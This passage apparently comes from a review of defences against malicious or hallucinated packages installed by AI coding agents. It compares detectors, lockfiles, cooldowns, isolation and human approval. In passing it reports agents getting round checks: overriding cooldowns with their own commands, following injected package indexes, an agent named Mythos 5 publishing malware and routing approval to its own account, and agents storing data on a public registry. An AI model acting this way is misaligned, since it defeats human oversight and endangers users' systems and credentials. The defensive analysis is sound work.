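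Raj and Sahu trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to judge packages that exist. It uses ten features, eight of them based on the package's name. The other two, the number of listed maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, provide 82% of the signal. A one-line rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link matched or beat the random forest on all seven test sets. Each set contained only 2 to 12 invented names, so the near-perfect scores are uncertain.

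The rule would also be easy to evade, since an attacker can add a link to GitHub. It may penalize honest publishers too, because PyPI's public data usually doesn't include maintainers, and new packages may not have a link yet.

When the detector flagged a name, Raj and Sahu's program prompted the model to try again, then passed the question to a larger Llama model. The program produced code with no flagged packages for 76% of 300 questions, many of which Raj and Sahu had written to elicit invented names. The larger model solved only 14 of the 85 questions it received and often invented the same names as the smaller one. Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from a different family as the backup, but did not test this.

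*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that gives each warning a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%, while a package that appeared within the past 180 days and lists no author gets about 30%. A team could block the first automatically and have a person review the second. The 30% is the researchers' guess, and the detector is designed to adjust it as people confirm or reject its warnings.

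Hillah and colleagues tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. Checking the age and author of existing packages added ten warnings, all about two young packages named in the prompts. They counted every existing package as safe, so all ten were false alarms by definition, and precision fell from 95.6% to 91.5%. They don't claim that either package is malicious. The result therefore shows how much the extra warnings reduced precision, but not whether they would catch an attack. The models invented no packages in 1,134 answers to more ordinary programming tasks, which mostly involved well-known libraries.

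The two detectors use similar evidence but respond to it differently. Raj and Sahu's detector rejects suspicious packages, which penalizes legitimate new packages. Hillah and colleagues' detector leaves doubtful cases to a person, who may not be available when an agent is working overnight.

### Approved lists, lockfiles and internal indexes

An organization can also limit its agents to a list of approved packages. The list blocks typosquats and invented names even after an attacker has registered them, but somebody has to review each new package and all its dependencies. An agent that can't get a package it needs may also write a substitute, as Matter's agents did.

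A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with hashes. Installing from it gives the same packages each time, which keeps out malicious releases published later. But it also preserves earlier mistakes, such as a typosquat or a version with a known flaw. An agent that is allowed to regenerate the file can introduce new mistakes, and few people will read a long lockfile to find them. When Willison ran pip's new lock command on two packages, it wrote 519 lines to cover them and their dependencies.

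A company can prevent dependency confusion by using a single internal index that holds its private packages and copies of the public ones it uses, because pip then has no second source to choose from. This protection fails if the agent follows a README that adds another index, as most agents did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, so the company also has to block other indexes on its network.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these three measures with agents. They are standard security practice, and there is no obvious reason they would work less well for an agent, as long as the agent can't change the settings.

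### How many attacks a cooldown would have stopped

A cooldown delays the installation of new releases, which gives others time to find malware in them. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

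The result is less favorable in a larger collection of 4,229 malicious npm versions, where 76% had a public advisory within a day and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after npm has removed the malware, so a cooldown would probably have stopped a larger share than these percentages.

Other counts are broadly similar. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) notes that a 12-hour cooldown would have been enough to avoid both the axios and Nx attacks. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week. These counts leave out malware that nobody has discovered.

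They also mostly concern popular packages, where people notice malware quickly. A cooldown is much weaker against slopsquatting, because an attacker can register an invented name and wait. If hardly anyone installs the package, it may still be in the registry when the cooldown ends. Datadog also warns that attackers may delay their code to outlast the cooldown, and that malware takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. Npm's decision to block most install scripts may lead more attackers to write malware that runs after installation.

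A cooldown's effect also depends on how it is configured. Since version 11, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default, but unless the user sets the cooldown explicitly, pnpm still installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements. Pip, uv, npm and several other tools also offer cooldowns.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted its cooldown, and most chose seven days. The cooldown delays only Dependabot's own updates, so it has no effect when a coding agent runs an install command itself.

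Santos-Grueiro mainly studied a different pnpm rule, which refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one, for example because it lacks provenance. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day cooldown would not reliably have stopped. But the attackers could have avoided 15 of the 17 flags by adding evidence of their own. The rule also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One security fix that a maintainer published by hand caused 14 of those failures.

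### Delayed fixes and free riders

The main objection to cooldowns is that they delay security fixes as well as malware. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that users often can't wait for a fix. The delay is a serious problem when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It matters less for the vulnerable versions in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, because their flaws were years old and the agents needed a newer version, but not one released that week.

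Cooldowns can delay urgent fixes, so the usual solution is to allow exceptions. RubyGems explains that users of Bundler, a Ruby package manager, can turn off the cooldown for a single update by adding an option to the command. That option overrides the project's settings, so an agent that can write its own commands can override them too. The cooldown would restrict such an agent only if a person or a separate program controlled the exceptions. Nobody has measured whether delayed fixes cause more harm than cooldowns prevent.

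*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes a different objection, that people who wait depend on others to install the malware and get hacked. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to report the malware. This is partly right, but security companies' scanners also install new packages, usually within minutes or hours, and the malware that Mythos 5 published apparently reached only scanners before PyPI removed it. Scanners would keep working if everyone else waited a week, though they might miss malware that activates only on a real user's machine.

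The article proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue while scanners and volunteers examine it, as the Linux distribution Debian holds packages for 2 to 10 days. A queue would protect people who never set a cooldown, and agents couldn't turn it off. It would also alert maintainers to releases they hadn't authorized. But someone would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait, and PyPI's small safety team is already busy. The article suggests charging companies for faster review.

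### Isolation, network limits and credentials

The remaining safeguards assume that a bad package will sometimes get through. An isolated environment keeps the package's code away from the rest of the computer, network limits keep it from sending data out, and giving the agent few credentials leaves little to steal. These are long-established practices, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much harm they prevent when agents install packages. Bagmar and Saraf's results don't show this either, since in one scenario they gave Codex full access to the system so that it could reach their test index.

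The Mythos 5 incident shows why the three measures work better together. The scanner that leaked its owner's credentials had access to them and could send them out. Isolating it would have done little good without also removing the credentials or restricting its network access.

Network limits also have a weakness, because an agent must reach a registry to install packages. OpenAI's agents used RubyGems to store web pages they had copied, and malware could upload stolen data to a public registry in the same way. An internal index that allows downloads but not uploads would prevent this.

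### Human approval

A person can be asked to approve an install, but this helps only if the request shows what they need to check. The command `pip install -r requirements.txt` shows neither the packages nor their sources. Bagmar and Saraf recommend prominently displaying any added index and showing the contents of the requirements file before the command runs, which is sensible but untested. People also approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so approval is a weak safeguard if requests are frequent.

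Requiring approval for releases is more promising than requiring it for installs, because releases are much rarer. With npm's staged publishing, an agent that has only a project's token can't make a release public by itself.

In Santos-Grueiro's data, a setting that refuses uploads made with a token would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases. It would have stopped none of the other 21, which came from accounts that attackers had taken over. Requiring approval also does little if an agent opens its own account, as Mythos 5 did, because the approval request would go to the agent.

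### Which safeguards cover which attacks

In the table, "bad version" means a genuine release with a known flaw, and "compromised release" means malware published under a real package's name.

| Safeguard | Wrong name | Wrong source | Bad version | Compromised release | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security prompt | Not measured | Often, if it mentions sources | If it mentions versions | Unlikely | Small tests |
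| Automatic pre-install check | Lookalike, missing or very new names | Yes, for commands it can read | Yes, if a fix exists | Unlikely | Tested on the scenarios it was built for |
| Name classifier | Some | No | No | No | Tested only on code that models wrote |
| Approved list | Yes | Only if it specifies the source | Only if it specifies versions | Only if it specifies versions | None |
| Lockfile with hashes | Only if the original choice was right | Only if the original choice was right | No | Yes, if published after the lockfile | None |
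| Single internal index | Only if it excludes unapproved packages | Yes, if the network blocks others | Only if someone removes old versions | Only if it delays new releases | None |
| Cooldown | Only recently registered names | Unreliable, because the index supplies the dates | No, and it can delay the fix | Usually | None, but replays of past attacks |
| Isolation, network limits and few credentials | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | No measurements, only incidents |
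| Human approval of installs | If the person notices | If the request shows the source | If the request shows the flaw | Unlikely | Tested on dangerous commands, not installs |
| Human approval of publishing | No | No | No | Yes for stolen tokens, but not for stolen accounts | None, but a replay of a similar rule |
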